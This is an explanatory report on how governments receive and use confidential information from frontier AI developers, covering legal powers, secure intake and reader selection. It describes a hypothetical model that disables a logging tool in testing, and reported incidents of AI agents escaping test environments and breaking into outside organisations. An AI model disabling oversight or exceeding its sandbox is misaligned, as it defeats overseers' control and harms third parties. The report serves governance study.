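# Government capacity to absorb and act on confidential disclosures from AI developers

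## What governments are told in confidence and what they need to use it

A confidential disclosure here means any information or model access that an AI developer gives a government body and does not make public. Companies that build the most capable AI models let official testers use a model before its release, and they share test results, internal risk assessments, security details and incident reports. They make some disclosures voluntarily, under agreements with government testing institutes. Laws such as the EU AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California statute on the largest AI developers, require others. Using this material is new work for most governments. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for such reporting, described the abilities involved as a new "muscle" that governments would have to grow.

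Suppose a developer sends a government office an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and a hundred-page risk report. To use them, the office needs a legal or agreed basis for getting the material and a safe place to keep it. It needs staff who can understand the report and check its claims, and a way to bring their findings to someone who can delay a release or demand a stronger safeguard. It also needs to retain what it learned for when the next model arrives some months later.

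### The kinds of disclosure

Officials learn most from access to the model itself. By May 2026 the US testing centre, then named CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, so an outsider who tests it measures the safeguards and the underlying ability together. With the safeguards off, a tester can see what the model could do for someone who stole it or persuaded it to ignore its restrictions.

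Developers can give governments access to much more than the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the UK AI Security Institute received to test the company's defences against biological misuse: prototypes of unreleased safeguards, model variants without certain guardrails, and internal policy guidance. The testers could also read the chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning) of the models OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI switched off some defences during the tests so that the institute could probe one component at a time.

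Some test results are already public, since developers publish many scores in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. In private, they can also share the code and data behind a score, and scores for models that nobody outside the company has used. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report how far their internal models differ from their public ones, for example if there is a sudden jump in cyber-offence capability. This would tell officials about a new capability before customers or attackers encounter it, though how dangerous it is may still be unclear. Benchmarks often miss important capabilities, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, and it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk.

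An internal risk assessment contains the developer's reasoning about why a model is safe enough to use or release. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 runs to more than 100 pages, and the company redacted an appendix from the public version. It also gave non-public materials to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a review of the section on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had argued in that section that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It is unclear how much that finding depended on the non-public materials and how much on the reviewers' skill. A government reader with neither would have had little to work with beyond the company's published argument.

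Assessments of internal use fill a larger gap, because models used only by a developer's own staff leave none of the public traces that a product launch does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot find out unaided which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of their internal computing goes to such models, how long the models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A shift of computing towards internal use would suggest to officials that AI is taking over more of the company's research. The figures on autonomy and review would indicate how large an internal accident could become.

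Publishing some security details would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards, which catch violations by hostile users or by the model itself. They see little danger in describing alignment practices publicly, but the design of a monitoring system could expose its weak points. They would have developers share that design, along with the more sensitive results of attempts to break their own safeguards, only with regulators and trusted outside reviewers. An official can learn from those results how a safeguard fails, whereas a public document might record only that it exists. Even when disclosure is confidential, developers have a reason to withhold this information, because the regulator may find the safeguards inadequate.

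Incident reports are the most urgent disclosures. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, allows 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on severity. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to receive reports of near misses as well, which let officials study a failure before it hurts anyone. When they wrote, the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems.

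### Safety institutes and regulators

The main US federal recipient of confidential disclosures is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, called CAISI until autumn 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The UK AI Security Institute works with developers to find weaknesses in their systems. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the institute's purpose as equipping governments to understand AI's risks and helping developers improve security. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Japan, Canada, Singapore and other countries run smaller institutes that study and test advanced AI. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers'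 reports under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act gives a comparable role to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

These bodies differ most in what they can do if a developer refuses. Safety institutes, such as CAISI and the UK institute, study and test advanced AI but usually have no power to compel or punish anyone. Regulators, such as the AI Office, have legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. The state offices are closer to regulators, because the law requires developers to report to them.

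Regulators in older fields routinely see confidential material. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites inspectors in drug factories, tax authorities with access to a firm's accounts, and antitrust officials who subpoena commercial records. In each case the state first decided what firms must do, and its right to information followed from that. Governments had mostly not made that decision about AI when the paper appeared, and newer laws in California, New York and the EU settle it only partly.

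An institute can influence developers without regulatory powers. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the vulnerabilities that British and American government testers found to strengthen their safeguards. If a developer disagrees with a finding, however, the institute needs an ally with authority. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal obligation to listen to CAISI. The UK institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence across government, partly because some of its staff hold or have held other senior government posts.

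In the United States, then, the federal centre handles unreleased models but cannot itself order a developer to do anything, while state offices are legally entitled to reports but receive internal-use risk assessments only as quarterly summaries. Outsiders also know little about the terms of federal testing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had filed a freedom-of-information suit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

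### Absorptive capacity

Management researchers have long studied a similar problem in firms, which often depend on outside knowledge. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new external information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. The definition also applies to government bodies, except that their ends are public.

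Cohen and Levinthal's central claim is that the ability to absorb and use new information depends largely on prior related knowledge. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so a reader without those concepts may take in a document's words but be unable to use them. They cite a comparison in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first language, in part because the Pascal students better understood what various programming concepts meant. An official who has run a capability test has the same kind of advantage when reading a developer's test report.

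Such an office needs more than one brilliant specialist. Cohen and Levinthal call the person who translates outside knowledge for colleagues a gatekeeper, and they argue that the translation fails unless the colleagues have a fair amount of background themselves. Nor can an organisation simply buy the capacity by hiring people or engaging consultants, because much of what makes expertise useful is familiarity with the organisation's own routines and needs, which newcomers acquire slowly. The most severe consequence is what they call lockout. An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer tell which developments matter, so it sees no reason to invest again. A ministry with no AI specialists is therefore badly placed to notice that it needs some, and catching up grows more expensive the longer it waits.

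*Absorptive capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002), a review of research on the subject, separates potential from realised capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire outside knowledge and assimilate it. Realised capacity is the ability to transform that knowledge, so that it fits with what the organisation already does, and to exploit it. An organisation can have a lot of potential capacity and still do nothing with what it has learned.

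*Absorptive Capacity* (Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues, 2008) describes a British internet company of about 200 people that had bought a competitor. Some managers saw that the competitor's staff were better at looking after existing customers, but the sales manager preferred to keep hunting for new ones. The better method spread only after its main advocate had won senior management's backing and the sales manager and several of the sales staff had left. The managers knew enough to recognise the better method, but getting it adopted took a power struggle. According to Transformer, CAISI similarly had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but little influence over what the government did.

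The theory comes from studies of companies and their research spending, and less research supports applying it to government. Easterby-Smith and colleagues included a public hospital trust among their three cases. Harvey, Skelcher and colleagues, in *Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment*, applied the idea to the performance of public organisations, and Butler and Ferlie (2019), in *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, examined it in two English public agencies. All of this work concerns management knowledge and public services. The theory is still a reasonable guide to where things go wrong when governments receive secret technical material from AI companies, but it gives no basis for predicting how often they do.

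### Six stages of use

A government office also faces problems the theory of the firm does not cover. The developer may withhold what it knows, and it will share little with an office that cannot keep a secret. Kolt and colleagues therefore list four things a government recipient needs: information security, technical competence, governance capacity (the resources and legal authority to respond) and enough independence to respond impartially.

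Their list has no separate entry for verification, but arguably should have one. Banks tend to game their supervisors' stress tests, and *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that AI firms might likewise manipulate the information they share. Charnock and colleagues accept that a report alone is hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published safety frameworks and reports leave a record that regulators can use if a claim proves false. That deterrent works only if someone keeps the record and can compare it with the facts.

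Combined, these accounts give six stages.

| Stage | What the office does | What it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain | Gets the model, report or data | Legal power or an agreement | Acquisition, in Zahra and George |
| Protect | Keeps the material from leaking | Secure systems and rules on who may read what | Information security, in Kolt and colleagues |
| Understand | Picks out what matters and grasps it | Skilled staff, and a way to sort more pages than they can read | Prior related knowledge, in Cohen and Levinthal |
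| Check | Finds out whether the claims are true | Model access, test equipment, outside experts | The limits of reporting, in Charnock and colleagues |
| Act | Turns a finding into a decision | Authority, or a route to someone who has it | Exploitation, in Zahra and George; governance capacity and independence, in Kolt and colleagues |
| Retain | Keeps records, skills and people | Continuity when staff and governments change | Cumulative learning and lockout, in Cohen and Levinthal |

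Each stage depends on the others, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer's unreleased model switches off a logging tool in 3 of 200 test runs. The developer mentions these runs on page 94 of its risk report and blames a fault in the test software. The model actually disabled the tool because logging slowed its work. A well-prepared office would notice the passage, repeat the test, find the real cause and have the release delayed until the developer fixed the problem.

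If the office has no right to reports on unreleased models and no agreement to receive them, its analysts never see page 94. If it leaked an earlier report, the developer's lawyers may cut the page before sending this one. Staff who have never run such a test will read the passage as a note about software. Skilled staff without access to the model will suspect something but have to accept the developer's explanation. Even repeating the test successfully achieves nothing if the analysts' memo goes to a department that can neither delay the release nor persuade the developer to delay it. And even if the office gets all of this right, both analysts may then leave without passing on their notes. When the next model disables its logging in a single run and the developer again blames the test software, nobody in the office will know that the same explanation was false last time.

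## Legal power to demand information and to act on it

In the hypothetical case of the disabled logging tool, the office needed separate legal powers to see the developer's risk report, rerun the test, and delay the release. A government body may be able to demand documents, demand access to the model, keep the material and share it lawfully with other officials, order the developer to make changes, and punish a developer that refuses or gives false answers, but few bodies have all five powers.

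One reason is that the powers intrude on a company to different degrees. A demand for documents mostly covers what the company has already written down. Access to a model exposes the company's most valuable asset, and an order to withdraw a product can cost it billions, so legislators have reason to attach more conditions to those two powers. Governments also divide the work among agencies. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, writes standards with the cooperation of industry, and companies would probably be warier of it if it could fine them.

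Other American agencies have compulsory powers that the centre that tests the models lacks. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Earlier that year the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

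A right to share material matters as much as a right to obtain it. Suppose an agreement lets only the institute's own staff see test results, and the staff find that a model can break into a common type of hospital software. The institute would need the developer's permission before it could warn the health ministry.

### How national and EU powers compare

The US centre and the UK institute rely on voluntary agreements, while the AI Office has all five powers over models covered by the EU AI Act. South Korea and Japan have each passed a national AI law, with very different results.

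South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Under Article 40, if the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand materials, send officials into the company's offices to inspect records, and order the company to stop or correct the breach. Article 43, as the National Assembly passed it in 2024, sets a maximum fine of only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The fine applies to companies that fail to tell users in advance about certain uses of AI, fail to appoint a required domestic representative, or ignore an order to stop or correct a breach. It does not cover refusing to hand over documents, so the ministry might have to issue an order before it could fine a company that withheld them.

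Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government collects information, analyses cases in which the misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Article 7 obliges companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures, but the Act contains no penalties.

| Body | Demand documents | Demand model access | Keep and share material | Order changes | Punish refusal or false answers |
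|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | No, voluntary agreements | No, voluntary agreements | Terms of the agreements, general federal law | No | No |
| UK institute | No, voluntary agreements | No, voluntary agreements | Terms of the agreements, general UK law | No | No |
| AI Office, as part of the European Commission | Yes, Article 91 | Yes, Article 92 | Article 78 | Yes, Article 93 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, Article 101 |
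| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, on suspicion of a breach, Article 40 | No express power, but officials can inspect premises and records | General secrecy duties of officials | Yes, to stop or correct a breach, Article 40 | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order, none listed for withholding documents, Article 43 |
| Japanese government | Can ask, with a duty to cooperate but no sanction | No | General secrecy duties of officials | No, guidance and advice only, Article 16 | No |

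Government bodies with more legal power do not necessarily get more information about AI models. British and American testers have examined unreleased models by agreement with developers, while the EU AI Office's rights depend largely on a model reaching the EU market.

### The AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, could first use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid because member states share it with the Commission. For general-purpose models, however, the Commission imposes fines directly.

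Four pages of the European Commission's online copy of the current EU AI Act cover most of these powers: *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on measures and *Article 101* on fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three as steps of increasing severity.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must draw up anyway, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. Requests must serve that purpose, so officials cannot use the article merely to learn where the technology is heading. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company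 stays fully responsible for what they send. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement, can ask the Commission to make a request.

Officials must specify what information they want, so this power depends on their expertise. An official who knows how developers run capability tests can ask for the transcripts of failed runs. Without that knowledge, the official will ask for "all relevant safety information" and the developer will send a carefully edited summary. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

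Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance if the provider's information was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

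The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, goes considerably further than the Act's wording suggests. Access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot stall the evaluation. It can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could record the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

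Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined. Before requiring mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission must have carried out an evaluation under Article 92 that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An alarming document is therefore not enough by itself, and an office that cannot evaluate models cannot use this power. Withdrawal and recall do not require a prior evaluation, but they must meet the general test of being necessary and appropriate.

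Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open the Act's "structured dialogue". If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by offering to change their behaviour. In emergencies, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement.

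Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is the same whether a company breaks the Act's rules, refuses a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. Article 101 has no lower cap for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. Those figures match Article 99, which covers misleading national authorities. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company of Alphabet's size.

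The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, so one that carelessly blamed its test software for a model's behaviour could be liable even if it believed the explanation. But the procedure is slow. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and, under the implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to act, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Frontier models are often obsolete within one or two years, so a fine works mainly as a deterrent. Interim measures and binding commitments are better suited to a model that people are already using.

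Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and information whose release would harm an investigation or public security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The article still allows the Commission and member states to exchange information with each other and to share it with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The implementing regulation extends the same duties to outside experts, who must also have proper security procedures.

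Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. This protects developers, but it can conflict with an office's need to retain what it learns. If officials delete the raw results of one evaluation, they cannot compare them in detail with the next model's results. They could argue that the original purpose includes monitoring a provider's successive models, and it would be sensible to state that purpose in the initial request.

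Confidentiality is further limited once the Commission accuses a provider of an infringement. The provider has a right to defend itself, so its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file, including documents that other companies supplied. A rival or customer that volunteers evidence is treated as agreeing to this access. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the provider's need for it in its defence.

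### The case for voluntary institutes and the case for compulsion

Supporters of voluntary institutes argue that developers share more with people who cannot punish them. OpenAI's disclosures to the UK institute, for example, went well beyond a standard compliance file. Engineers who show a half-finished safeguard to a tester hope for help repairing it, whereas a regulator could use the same disclosure as evidence. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to prepare for formal EU requests with legal review, accuracy checks and clear rules on who handles them. This is sound advice for anyone facing a large fine, but it means that engineers and officials communicate through lawyers.

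A government and a developer can also sign a voluntary agreement in weeks and revise it as soon as a new kind of risk appears, whereas the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Voluntary testing has produced results. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by its American counterpart. Since the American institute also relies on voluntary agreements, developers' goodwill alone does not explain the UK institute's results.

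The obvious weakness is that a developer can stop cooperating. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official described this as standing policy for new frontier models from American companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Even if the institute got access later, it had lost the chance to find problems before the models were released.

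Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that companies have good reasons to keep cooperating, because the institutes find flaws at no charge and refusing looks bad. Those incentives may well hold when a company is free to choose. In September, however, the pressure came from the companies' home government, and the embarrassment of refusing the British was unlikely to outweigh it. A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company facing contradictory demands from London and Washington might delay its British release. The EU could face the same conflict, though its larger market would give it more bargaining power.

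The other weakness is that developers do not have to act on an institute's findings. An institute may prove that a safeguard fails, and the developer can still release the model. Developers do fix many of the flaws that testers report, but in those cases both sides want the fix. The power to compel a repair matters when the repair would delay a launch or make a product worse.

The argument about candour is harder to settle, because nobody can observe what a developer would have shared under different rules. But a regulator need not begin with threats. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool and keeps its formal powers for concerns that these do not resolve. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According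 to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A voluntary institute could have asked for more but would have had no legal power to demand it.

That case favours giving officials a reserve legal right to information, though it does not show that the fuller answers will be frank. A government worried about candour could give a testing institute a statutory right of access but no power to fine, and leave punishment to a separate regulator. The two would need clear rules on which test results the regulator may see. If the regulator automatically received every result, developers would treat the testers as investigators.

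The British government has considered part of this. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. No such bill had become law by December 2026, and the institute still depended on developers' consent. A private member's bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes proposed creating an AI Authority instead of giving the institute new powers.

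Kyle's two promises would solve different problems. Arm's-length status would make it harder for a minister to redirect or close the institute, which is also the main purpose of American bills to write the US centre into law. Alone, it would not oblige a developer to hand over anything. Only the legal duty to permit testing would have given the institute a right to test the September models, and that duty would also need a penalty for refusal.

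### Models that developers never put on the market

Compulsory powers do not help if the law does not cover the model. Some of the most important disclosures concern models that a company is still testing or uses only internally, and lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act applies to such models. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A company can also choose never to release a model and use it only internally.

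The dispute became practical after two incidents during testing in summer 2026. An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three other organisations without permission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both.

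The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models "on the market", meaning that they first supply the models for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and Article 2(8) also excludes testing before a model is on the market or in service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary by Zhang Ying, argues that these definitions leave a structural gap because legislators had finished products in mind. It also cites safety experts' findings that OpenAI staff noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and let training continue. If so, the warning signs appeared during the period that the exclusions cover.

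Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny, which reports both views, adds that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

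Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025, *BioLaw Journal*) lend the Commission's reading some support. They hold that a system loses the research exemption once someone uses it in a real environment with real data, and the agent that entered Hugging Face was in a real environment. The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a planned exercise with human participants and prior approval, which hardly fits an accidental escape. Losing the exemption would also not be enough to trigger the duties for general-purpose models, which apply only if the provider has placed the model on the market. That requires supplying the model, and OpenAI did not supply the escaped agent to anyone. Scannell has the stronger case on the wording alone, but the Commission's reading better fits the Act's protective purpose,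 and a court may give that considerable weight.

Pistillo makes a different argument, that the Act could cover models a company's own staff use in their work. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. So if an American developer gave its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding agent, the model inside could fall under the Act. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would perversely cover weaker internal systems and exempt those built on the most capable models.

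The argument depends heavily on Recital 97, which also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would rely on that exemption, but officials could answer that a model which writes the next product's training code is essential to that product. A developer could also point out that recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and that Article 2 uses the phrase "putting into service" only for systems, not for general-purpose models.

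Another exemption covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. On this reading, a model trained to study how deception arises in neural networks would be exempt, but an agent that helps build a more capable commercial model would not.

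Even Pistillo's broad interpretation of the Act would probably not cover the Hugging Face incident, because it excludes testing done before any internal use. To apply the Act, officials would have to show that OpenAI was already using the model for its own work in the EU, or rely on the Commission's theory about effects on the market.

Officials can get more information if the developer later releases the model. According to Lexis+, a legal research service, the Commission regards some of the duties of providers as relating to the development stage. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks over the whole life of a model, including before release, so the AI Office can later ask for the records of earlier tests. Providers that have signed the Code of Practice must also describe how they have used a released model to develop other models, and whether they plan to use AI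 to develop it further over the next six months. Officials can learn something about unreleased systems from these answers, but they may still learn nothing about a model that the company never releases and has no reason to mention. By contrast, California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

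## Receiving confidential material and controlling who may read it

The government body has to decide who may read a developer's material, and for what purpose, before it arrives, whether the developer hands it over by choice or under a legal order. Intake starts with a written agreement on scope and use. The agreement should identify the model version or documents, the tests officials may run and what they may do with the results, including whether a regulator may see them and whether officials may warn people in danger without first asking the developer.

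The two sides then need a secure channel. Documents can go over an encrypted link to computers separate from the office's ordinary network. A model is harder to move safely. If the developer keeps it on its own servers and lets testers use it remotely, the weights never leave the company, but the company may be able to record the testers' questions. If the developer delivers a copy to a government facility, the questions stay private, but the government has to guard weights that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

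One named official should receive every confidential disclosure, with a deputy to cover absences. This person records what arrived, checks that nothing is missing and decides who reads it first. Otherwise a developer will send its report to whichever official it knows best, and two offices may each assume that the other is reading it.

The office also needs rules on who may open which files, on which computers, and whether they may copy them. A log of every access helps to trace a leak. It can also reveal neglect, for example if no biologist has opened the appendix on biological weapons after three weeks.

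Officials and the developer should also agree on which other agencies, outside experts and foreign governments may receive the material. Many will not need all of it. For example, a health ministry can have its hospitals' software patched without learning which model found the flaw.

The agreement should set dates for returning or deleting the material. Deleting a model's weights soon after testing makes sense, because an old copy may still be worth stealing. But a clause that requires deletion of "all materials" would also require the office to destroy its own test questions, results and reasoning. Article 78 of the EU AI Act can cause the same problem. In the United States, federal records law limits an agency's freedom to destroy its own reports, even if a company wants them destroyed.

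### The US centre's testing agreements

The US centre has testing agreements with five developers. In August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

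In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST says the agreements cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and other research. They support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Experts from several agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The models that developers supply with safeguards reduced or removed need stricter handling than the public versions, because a stolen copy would refuse fewer dangerous requests, or none.

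NIST's announcement covers scope and purpose but little else. It omits the rules for storing models, the kinds of staff who may use them, the date by which the centre must delete them, and whether a company can stop the centre from passing a result to another agency. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing the storage rules would help a thief. Publishing the deletion deadline would not help a thief, and it would let Congress check whether the centre had met it.

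It has also become less clear who receives the centre's findings. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the centre, now called CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office that had no formal authority over them. If those reports include test results, people not mentioned in the agreements may see them, and because the channel is informal, there may be no record of who read them.

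### Choosing the readers

Each additional reader might leak a document or have an account hacked. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 10 readers and about 39% with 100.

A short list can also fail if it contains the wrong people. A transcript in which a model sends odd commands to an industrial controller may seem meaningless to a software specialist but alarm an engineer who has run a water plant. In the example, adding that engineer to a list of 10 raises the chance of a leak by less than half a percentage point. Adding 90 officials who only want to be kept informed raises it by more than 30 points, and a summary would be enough for most of them. So the office should choose readers by the subjects they know, and add a specialist when nobody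 on the list understands part of the material. It can lower the risk further by giving that specialist only the relevant pages, in a supervised reading room.

Security clearances make it harder to get confidential material to the people who can use it. A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust someone with classified information. Even then, the holder may see a particular file only if their work requires it. Clearances can take months, and the United States normally grants them only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. If officials classify a developer's report, the people best able to assess it may therefore not be allowed to read it. Testers also cannot fully describe a classified finding to the developer's own engineers if the engineers who have to fix the flaw are uncleared. An office can reduce these problems by getting a few specialists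 cleared in advance and classifying only the passages that need it.

Developers also worry about readers outside government. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An intake office should therefore put that assurance in writing and ask the developer to mark the passages it considers confidential. Marking an entire report is less useful because agencies must still release any parts they can reasonably separate from the exempt ones.

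### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave security agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), the leading role in deciding which models the government examines before release. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

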